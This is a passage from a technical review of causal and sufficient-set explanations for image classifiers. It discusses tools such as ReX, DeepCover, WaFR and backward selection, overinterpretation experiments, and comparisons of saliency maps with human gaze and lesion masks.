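By the simplest test of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) shows where this test fails, using an election in which a candidate needs only one vote to win. Voters A and C vote for the candidate, and voter B abstains. The candidate would still have won if just one of A and C had abstained, so neither vote passes the test. The theory therefore allows us to change something else before applying the test. If C had abstained, the candidate would still have won, but only because of A's vote. That makes A's vote a cause, and the same reasoning applies to C's.

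Each pixel in the image is treated as a binary variable, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if the baseline replaces it. The outcome is 1 if the network gives the masked image the same label as the original, and 0 otherwise. The method needs only the network's labels, not its scores.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define a cause in these terms. A pixel p is a cause of the label if there is a set W of other pixels, called a witness, that meets two conditions:

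1. Masking W, or any part of W, leaves the label unchanged.
2. Masking W and p together changes the label.

The same definition works for regions. In the head-or-legs example, the legs are a witness for the head, because masking the legs alone leaves the label unchanged, while masking both the legs and the head changes it. A witness can also be empty, in which case masking p alone changes the label. The phrase "any part of W" excludes some odd cases. Suppose that masking the grass changes the label from "horse" to "cow", but masking both the grass and the fence leaves it as "horse". The grass and fence together cannot be a witness, because masking the grass alone changes the label.

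Halpern later revised the general definition, and Chockler and Halpern use the revised one. Under it, the cause in the election example is the pair of votes, since both would have to change for the candidate to lose. Each vote is only part of that cause. The original and revised definitions identify the same pixels as long as masking one pixel never alters another.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

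In this literature, a sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that is enough to keep the label, with no smaller set inside it that is also enough. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds two related definitions. A necessary explanation is a set of pixels that changes the label when it alone is masked, with no smaller set inside it that does the same. A complete explanation is a set that is both sufficient and necessary, with no smaller set inside it that is both.

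If either the head or the legs would be enough for the network to classify the image as "horse", each part is a sufficient explanation, and the only necessary explanation is the pair. If the network needs both parts, the only sufficient explanation is the pair, and each part alone is a necessary explanation. The complete explanation is the pair in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

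Kelly and Chockler prove that a sufficient and a necessary explanation of the same label share at least one pixel if the classifier is monotonic, which here means that revealing more of the image never changes a label that the visible part already produces. Suppose the two sets had no pixel in common. Masking the necessary set would then leave the whole sufficient set visible, so the label would have to stay, but masking a necessary set changes the label by definition.

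Image classifiers are not monotonic. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "ladybug" and gave the same label to a small subset of its pixels. Restoring a few more pixels (the paper says 10 in one place and 20 in another) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Restoring all the pixels changed the label back to "ladybug". A search for a sufficient set and an occlusion test can therefore mark entirely separate parts of an image without either being wrong.

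A stricter definition requires the pixels to keep the label across a collection of contexts, for example, no matter which other pixels are visible. A set of pixels that meets this definition does overlap with every necessary explanation, even if the classifier isn't monotonic. If the collection includes every possible image, the definition matches the "abductive" explanations used in formal logic. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider that version much less intuitive for images and compare against a single baseline instead.

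All these definitions depend only on the winning label, which can stay the same even when the model's confidence is very low. ResNet-50 recognized a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but gave the sufficient explanation the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define explanations that must reach a chosen share of the original confidence. The strictest kind, a 1-complete explanation, is complete and has the same confidence as the whole image. For the washbasin, this explanation contained 82% of the pixels.

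### Two measures of responsibility

Responsibility is a number from 0 to 1 that grades how far a pixel or region is a cause. Chockler's group has defined it in two ways:

- Witness-based responsibility, from the 2021 paper, is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of pixels in the smallest witness.
- Sufficient-set responsibility, from the 2026 paper, is 1/m, where m is the number of pixels in the smallest sufficient explanation that contains the pixel.

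Either number is 0 if no such set exists. Adding a pixel to its smallest witness gives the smallest necessary explanation that contains the pixel. Masking this set changes the label, and no smaller set inside it can do so, because that set would either lie within the witness, where masking changes nothing, or supply a smaller witness. Witness-based responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation containing the pixel, while sufficient-set responsibility uses the smallest sufficient one.

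A model with two regions, a and b, shows how they differ. Each region has the value 1 when visible and 0 when masked, and the network assigns the label if the score is above 0.5. The score is either the larger or the smaller of the two values. Each figure in the table applies to both a and b:

| Measure | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | What it tells about a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | How far the score falls if only this region goes |
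| Witness-based responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | How much else must go before the label depends on this region |
| Sufficient-set responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | How few regions, including this one, can produce the label |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much the region adds on average, over all orders of adding regions |

For max(a, b), masking a leaves a score of max(0, 1) = 1, so occlusion gives region a a value of 0. Region b is a witness for a, because masking b alone also leaves the score at 1, while masking both lowers it to 0 and removes the label. The empty set is not a witness, so k = 1 and the witness-based responsibility is 1/2. Region a alone produces the label, so m = 1 and the sufficient-set responsibility is 1.

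With min(a, b), masking a alone brings the score to 0, so occlusion gives 1. The witness is empty, so the witness-based responsibility is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. Neither region can produce the label alone, so the smallest sufficient explanation contains both, and each gets 1/2. The Shapley value is 1/2 in both models because each region adds 1 to the score when the regions are added in one order and 0 in the other.

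An occlusion map of the max(a, b) network would be blank, a map of sufficient-set responsibility would be at its maximum everywhere, and both would be correct. Witness-based responsibility has one advantage over occlusion here, because it distinguishes a redundant region, which gets 1/2, from an irrelevant one, which gets 0.

Dividing the image differently can change all of these numbers except the occlusion result, even though the network stays the same. Suppose b is the legs, and the network needs both the front and the hind legs if it can't see the head. Treating front and hind legs as separate regions lowers the legs' sufficient-set responsibility from 1 to 1/2 each, while the head's stays at 1. Witness-based responsibility is now 1/2 for all three regions, so it no longer shows that the head alone can produce the label. The Shapley value rises to 2/3 for the head and is 1/6 for each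 pair of legs.

### How DeepCover and ReX search for these sets

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2^50,176 possible masks. One forward pass is enough to check whether a set of pixels keeps the label, but showing that no smaller set inside it would do so is much harder. Chockler and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-complete, so nobody expects to find an algorithm that is always exact and always fast. Their tools therefore rank the pixels and use the ranking to build an approximate explanation.

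DeepCover, which members of the group presented in 2020, ranks pixels using a method from software debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by comparing which lines of code ran in successful and failed tests. Similarly, DeepCover masks pixels at random and compares the masked images that kept the label with those that lost it. It then adds pixels to a blank image, highest-ranked first, until the original label returns.

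ReX, the tool in the 2026 paper, replaces the random masks with a guided search:

1. It divides the image into four rectangles at random positions and masks them in every combination.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility that depends on which combinations kept the label.
3. It divides the successful rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while it divides the other, then swaps them.
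4. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
5. It repeats the whole search from 20 random starting divisions by default and averages the results for each pixel.

ReX then builds its explanation from the ranking in the same way as DeepCover. This explanation is always sufficient, because ReX checks that the network gives it the same label, but it may not be minimal, because ReX never tries removing pixels it has added.

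This search relies on the assumption that important pixels lie in important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially with images altered to deceive a network, but report that they don't encounter this in practice. By default, ReX also follows only the smallest combination that kept the label, so a single run can miss other evidence. For an image of a bus partly hidden by a person, the map was crude after one run. After more runs, it had peaks on both sides of the person, and by the hundredth run the strongest peak was around the rear tyre.

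The paper is inconsistent about which responsibility ReX computes. Its formal definition is the sufficient-set one, but the algorithm uses 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of masked rectangles, and the accompanying text describes the witness-based measure. A worked example then gives 0.5 each to two rectangles that the network needs together, which is the sufficient-set value. The witness-based value would be 1. This inconsistency makes the brightness of a ReX map hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the sufficiency of the final explanation.

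### Experiments on partly hidden objects

Partly hidden objects are a good test for these tools because the evidence is often in several separate pieces. In 2021, Chockler and colleagues tested CET, the forerunner of ReX, against DeepCover, RISE and extremal perturbations. They created a dataset called "Photobombing" by pasting patches over parts of the objects in ImageNet photographs. A good explanation should avoid the patch. More than 60% of CET's explanations did not touch it, almost 20% better than RISE, the runner-up. DeepCover's explanations were smaller than RISE's but overlapped much more with the patches.

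CET's advantage disappeared when nothing hid the object. On a set of pictures with a red panda at a known position, DeepCover found the panda in 76.7%, CET in 72.3%, extremal perturbations in 70.7% and RISE in 55.8%. The panda counted as found if the overlap was above 0.5, measured as in the localization tests.

The 2026 study compared ReX with eight other tools. Because most produce only a map, Chockler and colleagues added pixels in the order given by each map until the network returned to its original label, then measured the size of the resulting set. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. The results below are for ResNet-50.

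| Tool | Size on ImageNet (% of image) | Size on Photobombing (% of image) | Share outside the patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 3.0 | 97.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 4.6 | 85.1 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 5.1 | 89.2 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 7.9 | 88.0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 27.5 | 24.3 | 90.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6 | 29.6 | 85.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6 | 41.8 | 88.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 66.0 | 91.9 |

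The size comparison favours ReX because it ranks pixels to find small sufficient sets, which the other tools do not search for. Grad-CAM still comes within two percentage points of ReX, although it uses the last feature maps and never masks anything. On this network, the two methods agree fairly well about where a sufficient set lies.

KernelSHAP's explanations cover two thirds of the image, so they can hardly be selective, and 91.9% of their area lies outside the patch. This suggests that an uninformative ranking would score around 90% in the last column. ReX is clearly better than that, but most of the other tools are no better or slightly worse.

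ReX did better than Grad-CAM on one dataset and worse on another, so Chockler and colleagues' conclusion that it is superior on every measure they consider suitable is too strong. In photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, 64% of a ReX explanation lay inside the outline people drew, compared with about 32% for Grad-CAM. On ECSSD, a collection of complex scenes, ReX reached 62%, behind Grad-CAM with 67% and LIME with 65%. It is unclear why the order of ReX and Grad-CAM reversed. Speed was not a serious obstacle, since ReX took about six seconds per image, including the final explanation, and Grad-CAM took about four.

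### Small sufficient sets, large complete ones

Kelly and Chockler measured both kinds of explanation on ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and ECSSD, using two CNNs (ResNet-50 and MobileNet) and Swin-T, which is a transformer, a newer type of network. A sufficient explanation took 2,173 pixels on average, or about 4% of the image, with ReX's ranking and 14% with LIME's. With Grad-CAM's ranking, it took about 5% on ResNet-50 but 61% on Swin-T, so the ranking's quality depended heavily on the kind of network.

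The 1-complete explanations were much larger, and their size differed little between rankings. They covered 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. A region in the small sufficient set can thus be a tiny part of what the network responds to. A 1-complete explanation must also match the original confidence to four decimal places, and some of its pixels, which Kelly and Chockler call adjustment pixels, serve only that purpose. The figures therefore don't mean that the label itself depends on half the image. In the washbasin photograph, the adjustment pixels lowered the confidence from 0.757 to 0.6.

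The new label a network gives after a complete explanation is masked can also be informative. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "colobus", a kind of monkey. When the complete explanation, which included the muzzle, was masked, the label changed to "guenon", another monkey. The rest of the picture was enough for the network to choose a monkey, but it used the masked pixels to distinguish a colobus from a guenon. For the ladybug, the new label was "leaf beetle", and for the washbasin it was "toilet seat". A conventional occlusion map would not show these new labels because it records only the drop in score.

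### Redundant evidence

Photographs often contain several sufficient explanations. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a cat that a network could recognize by its ears and nose, by its tail and hind paws, or by its front paws and fur. This redundancy makes tests disagree even when each works as intended.

Two common tests can rate the same map differently. A deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and a good map makes the network's confidence drop fast. An insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a good map makes confidence rise fast. For a photograph of a starfish, the ReX map had an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but a mediocre deletion score of 0.32, where lower is better. Chockler and colleagues found four separate sufficient explanations in the picture, so the network could still recognize the starfish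 after losing several of them. The map for a photograph of a bison, which had only one region of interest, had a deletion score of 0.10.

They conclude that a high deletion score does not indicate a bad explanation. The model with two regions supports this conclusion, because no ranking can lower a score of max(a, b) until both regions are gone, while removing either region is enough to lower a score of min(a, b). A deletion score therefore partly measures how much redundant evidence the image contains. But this explains differences between images better than differences between tools. On the same ImageNet photographs, with the same redundancy, ReX had an average deletion score of 0.34 and GradientSHAP 0.10. Either GradientSHAP was better at finding pixels whose joint removal destroys the label, or removing its more scattered pixels disturbed the network in some other way.

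Redundancy also causes trouble for searches that remove one region at a time. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) developed one such search, WaFR, for images as large as microscope slides with billions of pixels. WaFR divides an image into 16 squares and replaces each in turn with a very coarse version of itself. If the effect on the class score is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level, WaFR divides the square into four and repeats the test. It ignores the other squares during this search, so it often needs only a few hundred forward passes.

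Danese and colleagues tested WaFR on artificial scenes with up to 16 copies of a checkerboard target. When the score was the average over the targets, WaFR found at least 95.6% of them. When the score was the minimum, so that every target was necessary, it found 98.8% of 16 targets. Under both scoring rules, removing any one target can lower the score. If the score were instead the maximum, removing one of two equal targets would have no effect, so no change in score would guide the search. With a real network the effect might not be exactly zero, but a minor region with a slightly larger effect could still divert the search. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can make a region that contributes to the prediction look unimportant. WaFR partly compensates by applying 127 random masks after the search, some of which may hide several copies at once.

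Testing combinations avoids this problem, but the computation grows quickly with the number of regions. WaFR's 16 squares have 65,535 combinations, whereas ReX's four rectangles have only 15. But if every rectangle contains a copy of the evidence, each is enough to keep the label by itself, so all four get the same responsibility and ReX stops dividing them. It then needs another random division to separate the copies from their surroundings.

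### Are pixels independent, and is masking a fair intervention?

The definitions assume that masking one pixel does not change any other. Chockler and colleagues argue that this holds even though the pixels of a photograph are correlated, and that to object on those grounds confuses correlation with causation. A horse's left ear makes a right ear likely, but the network classifies an array of numbers, and overwriting some of them leaves the others unchanged. They add that real obstacles, such as a person walking in front of a bus, also change only the pixels they cover.

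This reply is convincing if the question is what the network did with its input, because anyone can set each input number separately. It is less convincing if the question is which features of the scene led to the label. Chockler and Halpern write that there "may well be some causal connection between pixels", and that no current approach handles it. They imagine two linked pixels, where switching on the first turns off the second, and a network that labels the image "active" if either is on. Existing tools would identify the first pixel, but would not show that it had turned off the second, which would otherwise have produced the same label. Chockler and colleagues also accept that independence may fail for networks designed around human concepts, such as "has a beak", if those networks really learn causes.

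Masking must also remove the evidence for the label. If the network gives the blank baseline image the same label as the photograph, the explanation is by definition the empty set, and no pixel is responsible for the label. With another baseline, the same photograph could have a nonempty explanation. Kelly and Chockler let the user choose a different baseline, including another photograph, and define explanations that must hold for several baselines, but their experiments use only a single constant value.

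Chockler and colleagues argue that masked images are valid inputs because real objects are often partly hidden. This argument works for a patch over part of a bus, but it is much weaker for a sufficient explanation that leaves 3% of the photograph visible. Networks are rarely trained on anything similar, so their response to such images may be weak evidence of how they processed the original.

The approach has particular difficulty with labels that report an absence. If a network labels a brain scan "no tumour", there are no tumour pixels to keep or mask, and a tumour might have appeared almost anywhere. Chockler and Halpern argue that the general definition still applies, and that an explanation could be a set of healthy pixels spaced so closely that no tumour would fit between them. They concede that existing tools cannot produce such explanations, because these tools begin by ranking pixels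 and here all pixels are equally important.

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach, adding evidence to a scan that the network labelled "no tumour". They use ReX to find which pixels made the network label other scans "tumour", then shift a small area of the first scan towards those pixel values, step by step, until the label changes. In one example, the network had missed a tumour in the scan, and the altered area showed a small change that would have been enough for the network to report one.

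## How few pixels are enough, and are they the ones people would choose?

In the causal sense, a set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if it keeps the winning label, however low the network's confidence. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, required 99% confidence and still needed less than 5% of a small photograph on average. People recognised very little in the pixels that remained. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. But their search tries about half a million masked versions of each image, so it may instead be finding pixels that the network would not rely on in an ordinary photograph.

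### Backward selection

A sufficient input subset (SIS) is a small set of pixels S that meets the condition

f(x with only S visible) ≥ τ

where f is the probability of the predicted class and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The average colour of the dataset replaces all other pixels. Backward selection finds such a set in four steps:

1. Mask each visible pixel in turn, on its own, and record the probability.
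2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal leaves the probability highest.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left, and note the order of removal.
4. Starting from the blank image, restore pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches τ.

Suppose an image has only two regions, and the horse score is the larger of 8 from the head and 7 from the legs. Removing the legs leaves 8 and removing the head leaves 7, so the search removes the legs first and keeps only the head. To find the legs as well, one can mask the head and run the search again. The search never restores what it has removed, so a smaller set may exist. It also works on single pixels and does nothing to keep them connected, so its results are often scattered dots.

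An image in CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels, so the search takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 forward passes. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would take about four billion, so Carter and colleagues use a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. One backward pass estimates how the probability would change if each pixel were masked slightly. The method removes the 100 pixels with the smallest estimated drop in probability, then computes a new gradient, so it needs 895 rounds. It processes 32 photographs in one to two minutes. The network still has to reach the threshold on the final subset, so the subset is always sufficient, but it may be larger than the one the full search would find, because the gradient describes only small changes and ignores how the 100 pixels interact.

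### What was left for networks and people

Carter and colleagues tested three CNNs on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as "dog" and "ship". For images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the pixel subsets that were enough for the decision averaged 2.4% of the image for ResNet20, 2.5% for ResNet18 and 2.2% for VGG16, or about 25 pixels. Adjusting the networks' confidence to match their real accuracy enlarged the subsets only slightly for the two ResNets, to 2.9% and 3.5%, so overconfidence is not the main reason the subsets are so small.

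In another test, ResNet18 classified test images reduced to the 5% of pixels that backward selection had removed last. Its accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 95.2% on full images. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was no better than chance.

Four people tried to classify 100 partly masked images. They got 19.2% right when 5% of the pixels were visible, 40.0% at 30% and 68.2% at 50%. Guessing would get 10% right, and people get about 94% of full images right. Carter and colleagues think the participants used colour, since blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

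On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. The average ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of these pixels lay near the edges of the photographs. For a pizza they followed the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

### Real patterns or a product of the search?

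Carter and colleagues believe that the networks rely on real statistical patterns that people cannot see. As their main evidence, they trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image, then tested them on the selected 5% of each test image. A new ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy, almost the same as with full images, but only 51.3% with random pixels. The selected pixels therefore contain information about the class that carries over to new images, even when the new network has a different architecture.

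But the search selects pixels that support the class the first network predicted, so the selection itself can reveal that prediction. The accuracies in percent suggest that it does:

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

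The new networks' accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% accuracy when trained on full images but 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected. Discarding 95% of an image cannot add information about its class, so the extra accuracy must come from ResNet18's selection. The retraining results are therefore weak evidence that the photographs themselves contain strong hidden patterns.

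The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained on a selected tenth of the pixels and 64.5% when trained on a random tenth. A random tenth still gives a coarse picture of the whole scene, so the model can reach most of this accuracy without specially selected pixels. The right class was among the model's top five predictions slightly more often with random pixels (85.4% against 83.7%). We would expect this if the selection mainly reveals a single predicted class.

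The subsets transfer poorly between networks, which supports the view that the search exploits one network's reaction to masking. One ResNet18 classified the subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which had the same design and training data but started from different random weights, reached only 25.8% on the same subsets. VGG16 reached 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. The subsets were thus nearly as hard for other CNNs to recognise as for people, who reached 19.2% on a smaller set of images.

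All three networks were also slightly more confident on the 5% subsets than on the full photographs, possibly because the search removed evidence against the class. The higher confidence means the subsets do not simply preserve the networks' normal responses.

The positions of the pixels partly depend on the search too. With ResNet20, many lay along the bottom edge of the image because of how the program broke ties. When Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. On CIFAR-10, the batched version also selected pixels near the edges more often than the full search did. They used only the batched version on ImageNet, so the concentration of pixels near the borders of those photographs may not be a property of the network.

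Carter and colleagues also blanked a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with noise, blur and other damage, and its sufficient subsets grew. These results fit both explanations, since the network may have stopped relying on fragile patterns or become harder to mislead with missing pixels.

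The experiments show that a CNN can be highly confident when nothing a person would recognise is visible, but not that the same 25 pixels determined the label when the other 999 were visible too. Masking those 25 pixels in the otherwise complete photograph would test this more directly.

### Do different networks need the same pixels?

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ReX has to keep only the label and works with rectangles before it ranks pixels, so its sets are less scattered than those from backward selection. The average size depended strongly on the family of networks:

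| Family | Type | Average size of the sufficient set (% of image) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | CNN | 23–25 |
| ResNet | CNN | 13–14 |
| ViT | Transformer | 10–16 |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 5–8 |
| EVA | Transformer | 5–7 |

CNNs have both the largest and some of the smallest pixel sets, so the difference between CNNs and transformers does not explain the sizes. A small set does not necessarily mean that a network uses little of an ordinary photograph. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, and that networks with large sets may cope less well with masked images.

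The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured their overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. For the best networks of each family, it ranged from 0.14 between EVA and Inception to 0.30 between ConvNeXt and ViT. Differences in set size explain part of this disagreement. If EVA's set, at 5.4% of the image, lay entirely inside Inception's, at 23%, the coefficient would be only about 0.38. The actual value of 0.14 is well below that, so the two networks needed partly different regions.

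Kelly and colleagues found that sufficient pixel sets were larger for misclassified images, by 2.6 percentage points on average. Carter and colleagues had found smaller sets for misclassified images on CIFAR-10 and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes errors. The two studies used different networks, images and search methods, and one required a fixed confidence while the other required only the label. A general link between small sets and errors therefore seems doubtful.

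A search that gives different results each time could also produce low overlap. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, checked this with SEAMS, a method that learns how much of each pixel to keep, as meaningful perturbation does. SEAMS looks for the mask that minimizes

(p(masked image) − p(original image))² + λ·α

where p is the class probability, α is roughly the share of the image that the mask may keep, and λ is fixed at 2. Unlike extremal perturbations, SEAMS adjusts the size of the mask during the search. It fills the removed areas with a blend of two altered copies of the same photograph, one heavily blurred and one distorted by rotation, warping and changes of colour. It also crops, rotates and recolours the masked image at random during the search, so that the mask has to work for many variations.

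On ten photographs, ConvNeXt-Tiny kept an average class probability of 0.85 with α at 1.2%. The filling in removed areas mixes a distorted copy, with weight α, and a blurred copy, with the remaining weight. By the end of the search, almost 99% of the filling is therefore blur, and a blurred horse in a meadow is still a brown shape on green. So the result does not show that 1.2% of the pixels are enough by themselves, and Trędowicz and colleagues describe their masks as sufficient only in combination with the filling.

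When the search was repeated from five random starting points, masks for the same network had an average correlation of 0.84, both for ConvNeXt-Tiny and for ViT-S/16, a small transformer. The correlation between the two networks' masks was only 0.27, so randomness in the search explains little of their disagreement. Some of the remaining agreement between the networks may come from the photograph itself, since masks from a trained network and from the same network with random weights had a correlation of 0.28, although they shared fewer of their strongest pixels.

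Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the evidence depends on the architecture. However, they restarted only the search and did not train a second copy of either network, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from differences between individual networks. The poor transfer between Carter and colleagues' two ResNet18 networks suggests that two copies of the same architecture can also need different pixels.

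A sufficient set can differ from the region a person would mark as the object, even when the network uses sensible evidence. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark one or a few because those are enough for the network to assign the label, whereas a person asked to outline the strawberries would include them all.

### Where people look and what they mark

An early comparison asked people for something closer to a sufficient set. In *Clicktionary* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017), a web game for pairs, one player uncovered small patches of a hidden photograph until the other named the object. The later a patch was uncovered before the correct answer, the higher it scored. The resulting maps were fairly consistent between groups of players, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.60 in two experiments. For VGG16, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation had a correlation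 of 0.33 with the players' maps, and maps from a sensitivity analysis had 0.03. How similar the network seems to people therefore depends on how its evidence is mapped.

Eye tracking has the same problem. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of where people looked with attribution maps from a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The networks learned from class labels alone. The recordings came from 25 people without bird expertise who classified birds, one radiologist who read 1,083 chest X-rays, and 20 people who looked freely at faces. Each kind of network needed its own attribution methods, so differences between networks may partly be differences between methods.

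The X-ray results show that a network can match a radiologist's gaze more closely yet classify images less accurately. Stefani and colleagues trained one version of the transformer in full and another with almost all its original weights fixed. The fixed version had a gaze similarity of 0.65, where 1 means identical maps, but classified only 79 of 107 test images correctly. The fully trained version had a similarity of 0.48 and classified 87 correctly.

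Vision Mamba had the highest gaze similarity, 0.82, but the correlation between its maps and the radiologist's gaze was −0.01. It also had the lowest accuracy, with 68 images classified correctly. Stefani and colleagues conclude that its maps mark the right region but give the wrong strengths within it. A simpler explanation may be that both maps are spread over most of the image, since two diffuse maps can have high similarity without being correlated. For example, if the gaze map gives four areas shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network's map gives them 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the correlation is zero but the similarity is 0.99.

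Gaze is also an imperfect record of the evidence people use, since a radiologist may look carefully at an area in order to rule out disease there. Asking people to mark the evidence avoids this difficulty. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, did so for photographic composition, with labels such as "diagonal" and "rule of thirds". Three experts marked the regions that justified each label, for 1,327 combinations of image and label. Dadras and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 to predict the labels, covered different regions with the image's average colour and recorded the fall in the class score:

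| Covered region | Overlap with the experts' mask (Dice) | Share of image covered | Fall in class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' mask | 1.00 | 28% | 2.03 |
| Random mask of the same area | 0.28 | 28% | 0.38 |
| Mask from a network trained on human masks | 0.60 | 32% | 2.80 |
| Up to three segments chosen to match the experts | 0.67 | 17% | 1.31 |
| Three segments chosen with a template for the label | 0.41 | 39% | 1.75 |

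Covering the experts' regions affected the ResNet-50 over five times as much as covering a random area of the same size. But masks closer to the experts' choices did not always have a larger effect. Dadras and colleagues conclude that the regions people select and the regions that affect the classifier are related but not interchangeable.

Some of this is due to area. The segments chosen with a template lowered the score more than those chosen to match the experts, but they covered more than twice as much of the image. Per percent of the image covered, the segments chosen to match the experts lowered the score more (0.076 against 0.045). The trained network's mask did lower the score more per percent than the experts' mask (0.089 against 0.072), but this difference almost disappears when the covered region is replaced with blur. The study therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its headline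 comparison suggests.

### Marking the tumour and using the tumour

CNN Fixations covers the object well in localization tests, but that doesn't show that its maps mark what the network used. When a map misses the object, separate tests of the map and the network are needed to find out which is wrong.

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, did this for mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Dense breast tissue looks white on them, as many tumours do, and can hide a cancer. The audit used 1,345 images with a malignant lesion from 751 patients, three CNNs trained to tell malignant from benign lesions, and maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. It ran three kinds of test:

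- For localization, Jaheen checked whether the highest point of the map lay within 5 millimetres of the lesion that a radiologist had outlined.
- For faithfulness, Jaheen replaced up to 20% of the breast's pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, and checked whether the score fell more when the highest-ranked pixels went first than when the lowest-ranked went first.
- For reliance on the lesion, Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and subtracted the average effect of filling in up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

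Grad-CAM's highest point fell on 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts but only 44% of those in dense breasts. A random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so different chance hit rates do not explain the gap. Part of the gap arose because dense breasts had more calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), which the maps located less well than solid lumps. With adjustment for this and other differences between the images, Jaheen found a gap of 7.6 percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

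The reliance test suggests that faulty maps were not the only cause of the missed lesions. Filling in the lesion changed the class score less in dense breasts, by 0.34 points before adjustment and 0.24 after. The classifiers also did worse in dense breasts, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.820. If a classifier relies less on the lesion, its map should mark the lesion less strongly, so some of the misses may be accurate. But these results are averages over groups of patients, so they cannot show whether the maps missed the lesion in the same images where the classifier relied on it least.

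The maps passed the faithfulness test in 94% to 99% of the images, far more often than Grad-CAM's highest point hit the lesion. The test is easy to pass, because a map only has to rank pixels better than the same ranking reversed. It is still useful, because it can show that a map that misses a tumour marks pixels that affect the score. A hospital that checked only whether the highlighted spot lay on the tumour could replace such a map with a more convincing one, while the classifier still relied on other tissue.

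## How closely do attribution maps agree with occlusion and removal tests?

Most attribution maps predict the effect of hiding pixels better than a random map does, but the agreement is often weak, and the best method depends on the network and the test. Researchers measure agreement by comparing a map with an occlusion map of the same photograph, or by removing pixels in the order the map ranks them and recording the network's output.

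### Correlation with occlusion maps

An attribution value and an occlusion value have different units, so researchers usually compare only the order in which two maps rank the parts of an image. Number the n patches of an image from 1 to n according to each map, and let d be the difference between a patch's two ranks. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

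Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose occlusion ranks five patches 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a map ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. This correlation is low, and the patch with the largest removal effect ranks only third in the map.

Selvaraju and colleagues averaged this correlation over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007:

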